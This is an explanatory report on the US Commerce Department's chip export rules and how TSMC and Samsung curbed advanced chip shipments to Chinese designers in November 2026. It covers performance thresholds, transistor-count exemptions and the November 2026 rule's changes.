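# TSMC's November 2026 curbs on Chinese chip designers and the US export rule behind them

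## How a Chinese-designed chip is made abroad, and why US law applies

In November 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung Electronics suspended some shipments of advanced chips to customers in China. Both act as foundries, manufacturing chips that other companies design. The suspensions followed a US export rule that took effect on 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Those customers can generally still order TSMC chips made with older technology.

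The designers are Chinese, the manufacturers are Taiwanese and South Korean, and no American company has to be involved in the sale. US law applies because the factories depend on American technology.

### From design file to finished chip

A company in Shanghai might design a processor for AI data centres but own no factory. Its engineers lay out the circuit with electronic design automation software, for which Chinese firms have relied heavily on American suppliers. They produce a design file that describes the pattern of every layer of the chip. The designer already knows what the chip is for, how many operations per second it should perform, and whether it will share a package with memory or other chips. Nobody later in the supply chain can easily find these things out.

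The designer sends the file to a foundry abroad. In 2023, BIS extended its controls to Chinese design firms that use American design software. Observers thought the aim was to stop these firms from sending advanced designs to foundries in places like Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress.

The foundry, or "front-end fabricator" in the language of the US rules, turns the design file into a set of masks and uses them to print the circuit, layer by layer, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer carries many copies of the chip, called dies. Even with the design file and the wafer, the foundry may not know how powerful the product will be. Contracts can forbid it to analyse the customer's file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from a file anyway, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due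 Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges. But the foundry does know for certain which of its manufacturing processes it used.

The wafer goes from the foundry to a packaging company, which cuts it into dies, mounts them in a protective housing with electrical connections, and tests them. Such a company, like Amkor or ASE Technology, is called an OSAT, short for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. TSMC and Samsung also package chips themselves, but a designer can hire another company to do it, and then the foundry may never see the finished product. The packaging company knows how many dies are in the housing and whether memory was packaged with them, and together with the foundry it can estimate the total number of transistors.

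BIS was worried about this handover. Since 2023 it had told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. A customer could order dies below that count and then pay a packaging company to build them into something more powerful, such as a package of two 40-billion-transistor dies with 80 billion transistors in total. BIS had also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need a licence, and the warning sign did not cover them.

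The last step is delivery to the designer or to a firm that builds the chips into servers or other equipment, sometimes through a third country. This step matters most legally because US export rules apply when goods are exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a country. That is why the November news was about suspended shipments, although a foundry that cannot ship a chip has little reason to keep making it. BIS reported "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, so the paperwork may not show a Chinese buyer.

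Because a customer can misstate what a chip will do, BIS decided in January 2025 to rely less on the customer's word and more on facts manufacturers can check, chiefly the manufacturing process and the transistor count. Under the resulting 2025 foundry rule, a logic chip (one that processes data rather than stores it) made with sufficiently advanced technology counts as a controlled AI chip unless a listed exemption applies.

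### Nodes, memory and packaging

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. It is named by a length in nanometres (nm), though this is now more a label than a measurement of any part of the chip. A smaller number means that more transistors fit on the same area and that each uses less energy. The 2025 foundry rule sets its threshold at 16/14 nm. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes these nodes as a decade old, and ordinary phones, televisions and cars contain chips made on them or on newer ones.

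Leading AI chips are mostly made at nodes of 7 nm or smaller, which makes them faster and more energy-efficient, The Straits Times reports. The advantage is larger for AI than for most other uses because training or running a model consists largely of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel. Performance therefore grows with the number of arithmetic units on the die, which is limited by the die's area and the heat the package can shed. A designer who has to use 28 nm can fit fewer units into the same area, and each calculation uses more electricity.

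A processor's arithmetic units sit idle when they have to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this problem by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor, with far more connections between the two than ordinary memory has. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put certain kinds of HBM under control because advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, three companies dominate the HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

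Advanced packaging places a processor and its memory, or several processors, so close together inside one package that they work almost as a single chip. It can partly make up for an older node. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2025 that firms might get around the controls by grouping several chips from mature nodes in this way. That helps explain TSMC's terms for affected Chinese designers. It still accepts their orders at 28 nm and 40 nm, provided that the chip uses no HBM and needs no advanced packaging.

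### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces, cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made goods. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, controlled American parts generally bring a foreign-made product under US jurisdiction only if they make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a handful of embargoed countries.

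The foreign direct product rule can apply US law to a chip made in Taiwan even if the chip contains no American parts, because the rule depends on how the chip was made. If an American company builds an etching machine, for example, using its own technology of a kind that the regulations specify, the machine is a "direct product" of that technology. When TSMC installs the machine in a plant in Taiwan, it becomes a "major component" of the plant, and chips made there can fall under US jurisdiction. BIS (2022) defined a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and it regards equipment as essential if it plays a part in any production stage. A single machine can therefore be enough, regardless of what share of the plant is American.

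A direct product rule applies only to particular combinations of goods, destinations, users and uses, so US law does not control everything TSMC makes. The relevant rule here covers advanced computing chips shipped to any country. The November 2026 rule left that worldwide scope in place, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under a separate, older rule, any firm that uses US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for the Chinese company Huawei has been subject to US export controls since 2020.

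US jurisdiction alone does not mean that a shipment needs a licence, and BIS cautions readers not to confuse the two. The shipper first looks the chip up on the Commerce Control List, where entry 3A090.a describes the most powerful AI chips, and then checks whether the destination or the parties to the sale trigger a licence requirement. If they do, and no exception applies, the shipper must apply to BIS and may not ship until BIS approves. The severity of the requirement depends on how BIS treats applications. For HBM bound for China, the stated policy is a "presumption of denial", and CSIS describes the licence requirement combined with that policy as the true mechanism of what people call a ban.

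The rule's power over foreign chipmakers depends on their need for US technology. BIS maintains that making chips at advanced nodes requires US technology, software and tools. This is the agency's own judgement, but the conduct of TSMC and Samsung is consistent with it. Both need American equipment, and the November 2026 rule threatens foreign companies involved in evasion with temporary export prohibitions or a place on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to ship listed goods to companies on that list. Either penalty could cut a foundry off from new machines. The same law has had less effect inside China. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls, so the controls had not prevented their development.

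### The controls before November 2026

BIS built the present system in stages. On 7 October 2022 it began to require licences for sending chips above set performance thresholds to China, and it wrote direct product rules so that the requirement would also cover chips made in foreign factories. In October 2023 it redrew the thresholds, having learned that some chips outside them could train AI models nearly as well, and it extended the licence requirement to more countries. On 2 December 2024 it introduced the controls on HBM and made 140 additions to the Entity List. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, count these among four far-reaching updates in the last months of the Biden administration. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing of advanced chips that the government never enforced, and, on 16 January,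 the 2025 foundry rule.

Most of these measures were "interim final rules", which bind companies before the public has finished commenting on them. BIS has said it uses them partly to keep buyers from stockpiling, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The November 2026 rule, also an interim final rule, took effect the day it was published and is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

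### The sequence in November 2026

The announcement concerned Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and contained little to indicate that the rule would also affect foundries. It referred to "super intelligence" chips, using the term that an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in US rules. The provision on foundries and packaging companies is in the rule itself, listed third of the four changes in the summary.

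- 15 November: BIS (2026) dated its press release to this day, a Sunday. The release attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president.
- 16 November: BIS filed the rule for public inspection, so that companies could read the full text three days before it bound them.
- 19 November: The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the rule, and it took effect. On the same day the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments. The two companies had told Chinese customers that the chips would wait until the US government licensed them, according to a Korean summary of the report, 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, which adds that the volume involved was unconfirmed.
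- 20 November: Reuters reported TSMC's instruction on orders at 16 nm and below and the general limit to 28 nm and 40 nm. TSMC told the agency by e-mail that it would comply with the new regulations "as applicable" and that it does not comment on market rumours.

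## Deciding whether a chip is presumed to be an AI chip

A foundry must classify a chip before shipping it abroad. Whether the chip belongs in entry 3A090.a depends on its performance, which a foundry can rarely check. The 2025 foundry rule therefore requires foundries to assume that any logic chip they make with an advanced process belongs in 3A090.a until they can show otherwise in one of three ways. BIS (2025) gave companies until 31 January 2025 to comply.

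### The performance thresholds in 3A090.a

The entry uses two measures. One of them, total processing performance (TPP), measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, weighted by the length of the numbers it works with. The unit of arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate operation, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the product.

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets conventionally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs add up, and if it handles several number formats, the one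 with the highest TPP counts.

Many AI chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the weighting by bit length cancels this out. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

The other measure, performance density, relates that figure to the size of the silicon.

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

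The applicable die area includes every logic die in the product whose process uses non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in nearly all advanced chips. Entry 3A090.a covers a chip that meets either of these criteria:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor from 2020 that TSMC makes at 7 nm, meets both criteria. Nvidia's data sheet gives a peak of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplied by 16, that is a TPP of 4,992, slightly above the first threshold. The 8-bit speed is 624 trillion, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but only the ordinary "dense" speed counts towards TPP. The die measures 826 mm², so the performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

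The density criterion makes it harder to escape 3A090.a by building a smaller chip. Half an A100 would have a TPP of only 2,496, but its performance density would still be 6.04, so 3A090.a would still cover it. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 needs more than 676 mm² of advanced silicon to bring its density below 5.92, which makes it large and expensive.

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls under the entry only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A gaming graphics card with a TPP of 3,000 is therefore outside the entry, whatever its density. A non-data-centre chip that does reach 4,800 may still qualify for a licence exception that is not open to data-centre chips in 3A090.a.

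### Which chips the presumption covers

The presumption applies to what BIS calls an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit". This is a logic chip that the foundry made at the 16/14 nm node or below, that has non-planar transistors, or both. BIS defines "16/14 nm" by reference to a chart in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry publication.

In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, and a gate on top switches it on and off. In a non-planar transistor, the channel stands up from the surface like a fin, so the gate can control it from several sides. Most foundries introduced fins at about 16/14 nm, so the two conditions usually cover the same chips. But Intel's 22 nm process already had fins, so a logic chip made with it is covered despite the larger number in the process's name.

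The foundry must presume that a chip of this kind belongs in 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. The second presumption removes the more lenient treatment of gaming and other consumer chips. A 7 nm phone processor therefore starts in the same legal position as an A100, although its TPP may be a small fraction of 4,800.

Only foundries and packaging companies have to make this presumption. A distributor that later resells the same phone processor classifies it by its actual performance. The presumption also does not cover finished computers and similar equipment that have their own entries on the control list. BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packaging company.

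A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must follow every licence requirement for 3A090.a, which means applying to BIS before shipping to a Chinese customer. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 375 additional licence applications a year, a small number for a rule that covers every logic chip at 16/14 nm and below. BIS said most orders would need no licence because foundries earn the vast majority of their revenue from designers in places where companies could qualify for an exemption.

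### Three ways to overcome the presumption

The conditions below are those in force until the rule of November 2026.

#### A data sheet from a trusted designer

A foundry can rely on a designer's own figures if the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Approved designers are companies that BIS has listed by name, Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek among them. An authorized designer does not need to be on the list, but it must meet all of these conditions:

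- It has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country of Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and partners.
- It is not located in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, and has no ultimate parent company with headquarters there.
- It has agreed to give the foundry certain information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter.

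These terms were meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approved status, and its authorized status would have lapsed 180 days after it applied. Just before that date, BIS (2026) postponed the change to 31 December.

Under the text of the rule, a designer with trusted status must also supply a data sheet or another statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures must show that the chip is not in 3A090.a. Nvidia could not use this exemption for the A100, because its own data sheet puts the chip above the threshold. For such chips, a foundry can use a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which allows shipments to private companies outside China and the other D:5 countries for development, production or storage. The 2025 foundry rule also limited that exception to chips from approved or authorized designers.

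#### The foundry's own transistor count

If the designer does not have trusted status, the foundry can overcome the presumption by packaging the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attesting that the final package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. This exemption applied regardless of the designer's nationality, because the company making the statement had seen the finished product.

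#### A count by an approved packaging company

The designer can also send the wafers to a packaging company on a separate BIS list, and that company can make the same statement with the same limits. The list began with 24 names, including Amkor, ASE Technology, TSMC and Samsung. This exemption did not restrict where the company does the packaging, relying instead on BIS having vetted the company.

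Both transistor checks allow higher limits in later years, but only if the package contains no HBM. The limit then depends on the year in which the company completes the shipment.

| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | no higher limit stated |
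| 2029 and later | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

The rule leaves a gap in 2028 because it sets one higher limit for shipments "completed in 2027" and the next for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, the rule returns the limit to 30 billion for that year. BIS probably did not intend this, but a cautious foundry would have to take it into account.

The last paragraph of the note on the presumption describes when a foundry must treat a chip as a 3A090.a product, and it includes packages with a count "below 30 billion transistors". Read literally, that would cover exactly the chips that the two transistor checks exempt. In the explanation accompanying the rule, BIS instead describes the same case as a count "exceeding" the limit, which is the only reading that makes the exemptions work.

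Chip designers headquartered in China could never use the data-sheet exemption, because neither list of trusted designers is open to them. The transistor checks were their only way to get an advanced chip from a foreign foundry without a licence. Firms from other countries also depended on these checks. The main users were small and medium-sized designers without approved status, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean trade newspaper.

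### Counting the transistors

The basic calculation is one multiplication:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit on a square millimetre. The definition gives no figures for particular nodes, so a foundry uses the figures for its own process. If the package contains several dies, the company adds up their transistor counts. The sum includes only logic dies made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, so it excludes memory dies and planar 28 nm logic dies of any size.

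Nvidia has published the transistor counts and die areas of large processors that TSMC made for it at three nodes: the GM200 at 28 nm, the GP100 at 16 nm and the GA100 (the die inside the A100) at 7 nm. Dividing count by area gives each design's transistor density. The table applies these densities to the largest ordinary die, about 858 mm², since a standard lithography machine can print at most 26 by 33 mm at once.

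| Process | Nvidia die | Transistors | Die area | Density per mm² | Count on an 858 mm² die | Area needed for 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | GM200 | 8.0 billion | 601 mm² | 13 million | 11 billion | 2,250 mm² |
| 16 nm | GP100 | 15.3 billion | 610 mm² | 25 million | 22 billion | 1,200 mm² |
| 7 nm | GA100 | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 66 million | 56 billion | 460 mm² |

At 7 nm, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 460 mm², a little over half the maximum die size. Designers of large data-centre chips soon reach that limit, while a 100 mm² phone processor would have about 6.6 billion transistors, well below it.

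A single 16 nm die with the GP100's density cannot reach the limit of 30 billion transistors, because even at full size it would hold only about 22 billion. Reaching the limit would require a density of 35 million per mm², about 40 per cent more than the GP100's. But the "16/14 nm" label covers processes of different densities, so a foundry whose process can fit more than 35 million per mm² would have to calculate the transistor count of a full-size die. Packages with several dies always need a calculation. Two dies the size of the GP100 in one package would hold 30.6 billion transistors, which is over the limit.

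The 28 nm row is included for comparison. Planar chips from that node fall outside the presumption, so no one has to count their transistors. A 28 nm chip with a TPP of 4,800 would still need a licence under 3A090.a, but its low transistor density makes that performance much harder to reach.

The densities in the table come from finished products. A foundry's figure for what its process can fit will be higher, because real chips contain wiring, analogue circuits and external connections that take up room. BIS acknowledges that multiplying density by area may give a result "significantly higher than the true transistor count". The calculation is therefore a safe first test, since a chip whose estimate is under the limit must have a true count under it too.

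The difference matters for mid-sized dies. If a foundry rates its 7 nm process at 90 million transistors per mm², multiplying density by area gives 30 billion transistors for a die of about 333 mm². A 400 mm² die would be counted as having 36 billion and fail, although at the A100's actual density it would contain only about 26 billion.

For such borderline cases, BIS allows a more exact method. The foundry or packaging company can run standard design verification tools on the chip's design file (a GDS file) to estimate the number of transistors in the layout, including passive ones. The customer's contract may not give them access to that file, so a designer with a 400 mm² die may have to either open the file to inspection or accept that the foundry will treat the chip as controlled.

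### Why BIS counts transistors

A transistor count does not directly measure AI performance. Two dies of the same size from the same process can differ widely in TPP, depending on how much of the area the designer gives to arithmetic units, how fast the clock runs and which number formats the units support.

BIS accepted the cruder measure because the manufacturers can verify it without asking the customer. BIS considered a package under the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip.

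The A100 gives a rough check on that judgement. It has a TPP of 4,992 and 54.2 billion transistors, or about 92 TPP per billion transistors. A scaled-down version with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,760, well below 4,800. But its performance density would still be 6.04, because scaling a chip down in proportion doesn't change that figure, so it would still meet the second criterion of 3A090.a if it was designed for data centres. The chip would measure about 457 mm², so it would fail the quick estimate at 90 million transistors per mm² but pass a count from the design file.

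So an A100-like chip would have to shrink to about 17 billion transistors, with a TPP just under 1,600, before it was outside the entry altogether. A chip with between 17 and 30 billion transistors can pass the transistor check and still be a controlled AI chip. Passing only removes the presumption. A chip that meets the performance criteria belongs in 3A090.a whatever its transistor count, and it still needs a licence to ship. But once the presumption is removed, the foundry again depends on what its customer says about performance, which is the situation the rule was supposed to end.

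The presumption can also burden designers of chips that aren't AI chips. For example, a 500 mm² chip made at 7 nm to route network traffic might contain 33 billion transistors but do hardly any of the arithmetic that TPP measures. A trusted designer could rebut the presumption with a data sheet, but any other designer would need a licence, even though the chip is far below the thresholds. Ordinary chips also gain transistors with each generation, which is probably one reason the limits are higher from 2027 on.

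### How a customer can defeat the test

The simplest way to evade the rule is to give a false specification, but BIS now expressly bars foundries and packaging companies from relying on a statement by the end user or another party, except within the three exemptions. Lying about TPP therefore doesn't help an unknown designer. It can still help one that passes as a trusted company or hides behind one, so part of the problem is now verifying the customer's identity. Huawei, for example, used the front company Sophgo to obtain millions of AI chip dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China.

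Splitting a design is subtler. 이 describes the scheme US officials wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, divide a design so each part stays below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the parts. The article names no company that did so, and it is unclear how often anyone has succeeded.

Splitting a processor into smaller dies helps a designer only if the dies go into separate packages. If a processor of 50 billion transistors is divided into two dies in one package, the count is still 50 billion, because the packaging company has to add up the dies. This is why both checks apply to the final package and why only the foundry or a vetted packaging company may vouch for it. If each die has its own package, each package has 25 billion transistors and passes. The rule doesn't combine the counts of separate packages, even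 if they will later sit side by side on a circuit board. Using separate packages reduces performance, since moving data between packages is slower and takes more energy than moving it within one. The loss may be tolerable for AI work that can be spread over many chips, as most training can.

The performance density criterion provides some protection against this. If the chip had the A100's proportions, each half would have a TPP of about 2,300 and a performance density above 5.92, and would legally need a licence if intended for data centres. To avoid that requirement, the designer would have to misstate the chip's performance as well as split it.

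A third gap concerns dies that leave the foundry unpackaged. The transistor checks assume that a known company packages the chip and can attest to the result, so a bare die cannot pass them on its own. In May 2025, however, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China complained that this had left unclear whether a foundry such as TSMC could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without performing the checks in the 2025 foundry rule. BIS had issued guidance on companies headquartered in China and other D:5 countries on 31 May 2026, and the committee suggested similar guidance for companies headquartered elsewhere. The committee had in mind a front company outside China that receives bare dies and has them packaged without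 oversight by an approved company.

In November, BIS took the broader step of withdrawing both transistor checks from designers that are based in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any country for which the US requires a licence for advanced AI chips. Those countries include China and, since the November rule, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

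## What the rule of 19 November 2026 changed

BIS's November 2026 rule kept the presumption but withdrew both transistor checks from designers connected with certain countries. It also changed the list of destinations for which a 3A090.a chip needs a licence, after an argument in Washington over whether the 2025 foundry rule still applied outside China.

### The foundry rule before November 2026

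A separate part of the regulations lists the destinations and recipients for which a chip presumed to be in 3A090.a needs a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule had just extended that list to the whole world when BIS issued the 2025 foundry rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the foundry rule as a supplement to the AI Diffusion Rule.

After BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that the foundry rule had no effect in much of the world. The foundry would presume that a chip for a customer in Malaysia belonged in 3A090.a, but BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement for sending such a chip there.

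Deliveries to China clearly needed a licence, because that requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS also issued guidance confirming that a requirement dating from November 2023 still covered any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and that company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A subsidiary in Singapore that openly belonged to a Chinese group therefore needed a licence. The difficulty arose when the foundry did not know that a customer in Singapore had a Chinese owner.

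Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised this in a letter of 17 July 2026 to Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. The committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) reports her argument that the foundry rule "works only if the underlying license requirements are actively enforced". Otherwise, she argued, TSMC could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries, as it had done for Sophgo. She demanded documents from BIS under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

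Kessler had already partly answered this when he testified that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be breaking US rules. Warren acknowledges his testimony in the letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But the foundry rule was meant for cases in which the foundry does not know that its customer is a front, and a ban on selling to front companies does little in those cases unless the foundry also has to check. Warren cited press reporting that the gap might be letting high-end chips through to China, but the passage she quoted described the number as "unknown".

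John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised the same point in August. In a letter to Kessler, which the committee released, he asked BIS to clarify that the foundry rule "remains in effect". He disagreed with Warren about how the problem had arisen, and called the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule an important action. He also thanked Kessler for the May guidance, which he called "a critical step". A news report by Alexandra Alper applies that phrase to the foundry rule, but Moolenaar used it to describe the guidance.

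BIS had been maintaining the foundry rule. On 7 April 2026 it published a postponement of the deadline for authorized designers and restated the presumption and the three ways to overcome it. BIS would be unlikely to move a deadline in a rule it considered no longer in effect. It remained unclear whether a foundry had to do anything about an unapproved customer outside China that was not known to be Chinese.

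### The two exemptions BIS withdrew

이 reports that a designer can no longer use either transistor check if it is located in any of the following places, or if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there:

- Country Group D:1, to which BIS applies national-security controls
- Country Group D:4, the group for missile-technology concerns, which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
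- Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

China belongs to all three country groups.

Either connection is enough for a design house to lose the checks. This applies to one in Shanghai, even if a German company owns it, and to one in Dublin if its parent is a Chinese group. It makes no difference where the chip is packaged or how few transistors it has. The higher limits from 2027 on will not help these designers either.

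The remaining option is the data-sheet exemption, which Chinese designers cannot use. On 18 November they had two ways to overcome the presumption, and on 19 November they had none. A Singaporean designer is slightly better off. It cannot be an authorized designer, because Singapore is not in Country Group A:1 or A:5, but it can try to get onto BIS's list of approved designers.

Designers elsewhere keep their exemptions. A small company in South Korea with no links to the listed countries can still rely on its authorized status or on a transistor count. TSMC's large approved customers, such as Apple and MediaTek, can too, and their data sheets serve the same purpose as before.

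The rule's effect on a few countries is less certain. The licence requirement that BIS introduced in 2023 for D:1, D:4 and D:5 left out countries that were also in Group A:5 or A:6, such as Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6. The summary of the new rule says that BIS reduced the exemptions for designers in destinations "which face a license requirement for SI chips". If the old exception still applies, Israeli designers will probably keep the transistor checks, but the summary lists the three groups without mentioning an exception. An Israeli designer and its foundry would have to settle the point from the wording of the amended Note 1 to 3A090.a, which contains the presumption and its exemptions.

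The Secretary of Commerce can also extend the new licence requirement beyond the five named countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If the exemptions end wherever the licence requirement applies, as the summary suggests, designers in a newly added country would also lose both transistor checks.

### The rest of the rule

Most of the rule concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing such power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, or to those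 companies' subsidiaries. That threshold equals the combined performance of about 2,400 of Nvidia's A100 processors. Morrison Foerster notes that it also applies to the total across linked data centres. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue the service. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, except to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided that the shipper reports the transaction. BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its controls on the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training.

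The repeal and the new country list largely answer the question that Moolenaar raised in August. By amending the presumption, BIS confirmed that it is in force. A licence requirement now backs the presumption for China, the other countries in the three groups and the five added countries.

The gap seems to remain elsewhere. Suppose an unknown designer in the Philippines, which is in none of the three groups, orders a 7 nm chip with 50 billion transistors. The chip fails both transistor checks, so the foundry must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a. But the worldwide requirement is gone, so sending a 3A090.a chip to the Philippines appears to need no licence unless the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. If the designer secretly has a Chinese owner, the foundry is in much the same position as TSMC was with Sophgo. In his statement of 16 November,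 published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar welcomes the rule for closing loopholes but does not mention foundries.

### Three orders under the old and the new rule

The effect of the change depends on the chip and the designer. In the three orders below, a foundry in Taiwan makes the chip, packages it there and delivers it to the designer. None of the designers has approved or authorized status.

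| Order | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm AI chip with 25 billion transistors, Chinese designer | No licence if the foundry confirmed the count and the chip's performance was below the control thresholds | Licence needed |
| 16 nm television chip, Chinese designer | No licence once the foundry had confirmed the count | Licence needed |
| 7 nm chip with 13 billion transistors, Singaporean designer | No licence once the foundry had confirmed the count | Licence needed, unless the ultimate parent is American |

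#### The Chinese AI chip

At the A100's transistor density, this chip measures about 380 mm² and would probably fail the quick estimate, so the foundry would have needed the design file to confirm the transistor count. Once the foundry had confirmed it, the old rule lifted the presumption.

The foundry then had to classify the chip by its performance. A data-centre chip with the A100's proportions would have met the density criterion and needed a licence under the old rule too. If the designer had used more of the area for on-chip memory and less for arithmetic, the TPP might have been 1,500, below both thresholds in the entry, and the chip could have gone to China without a licence.

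These two chips have the same size, process and transistor count, and only the customer's performance figure distinguishes them. Since November both have needed a licence, whatever that figure is. The new rule stops a customer from passing off the first chip as the second, but it does so by controlling the second as well.

#### The Chinese television chip

A 100 mm² chip made at 16 nm with the density of Nvidia's GP100 has about 2.5 billion transistors, one-twelfth of the limit. The foundry could tell from the die area, without the design file, that such a chip was under the limit. The old check let through almost every single-die 16 nm chip, so for most Chinese customers at that node the presumption added little more than paperwork.

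These customers have seen the sharpest change. The foundry must now treat the television chip as a data-centre AI chip, although everyone involved can see that it isn't one. The designer can apply for a licence or redesign the chip for a planar 28 nm process, which the presumption does not cover. Opening its files or moving the packaging to an approved company will not change how the chip is treated.

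#### The Singaporean chip

The third chip measures about 200 mm² and passes even the quick estimate, which gives 18 billion transistors at 90 million per mm². Before November the foundry could overcome the presumption with its own count. If the chip had failed that count, the foundry could still have pointed out that BIS was not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, and no other licence requirement applied to an independent company in Singapore.

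The Singaporean designer lost both defences on the same day, when the transistor checks stopped being available for its chips and a licence requirement took effect for Singapore. If only the checks had gone, the presumption would still have had no consequence in Singapore, and if only the licence requirement had been added, the foundry could have used the checks to show that it did not apply to the chip. The licence exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing survived the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it does not cover this designer's chips.

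The effect on the Singaporean designer depends on who owns it. If an American company owns it, it still loses the checks because of its location, but the licence requirement for Singapore does not apply as long as the shipper reports the transaction. If a Chinese company owns it, it has lost more than an independent designer has, because the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies would apply wherever the foundry sent the chip.

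Whether a shipment needs a licence also depends on its destination. If the foundry shipped the independent designer's chip straight to a buyer in Japan, the presumption would still apply, because it depends on the designer. But Japan is not on the list of destinations, so the shipment would apparently need no licence.

### The 16/14 nm line dates from 2025

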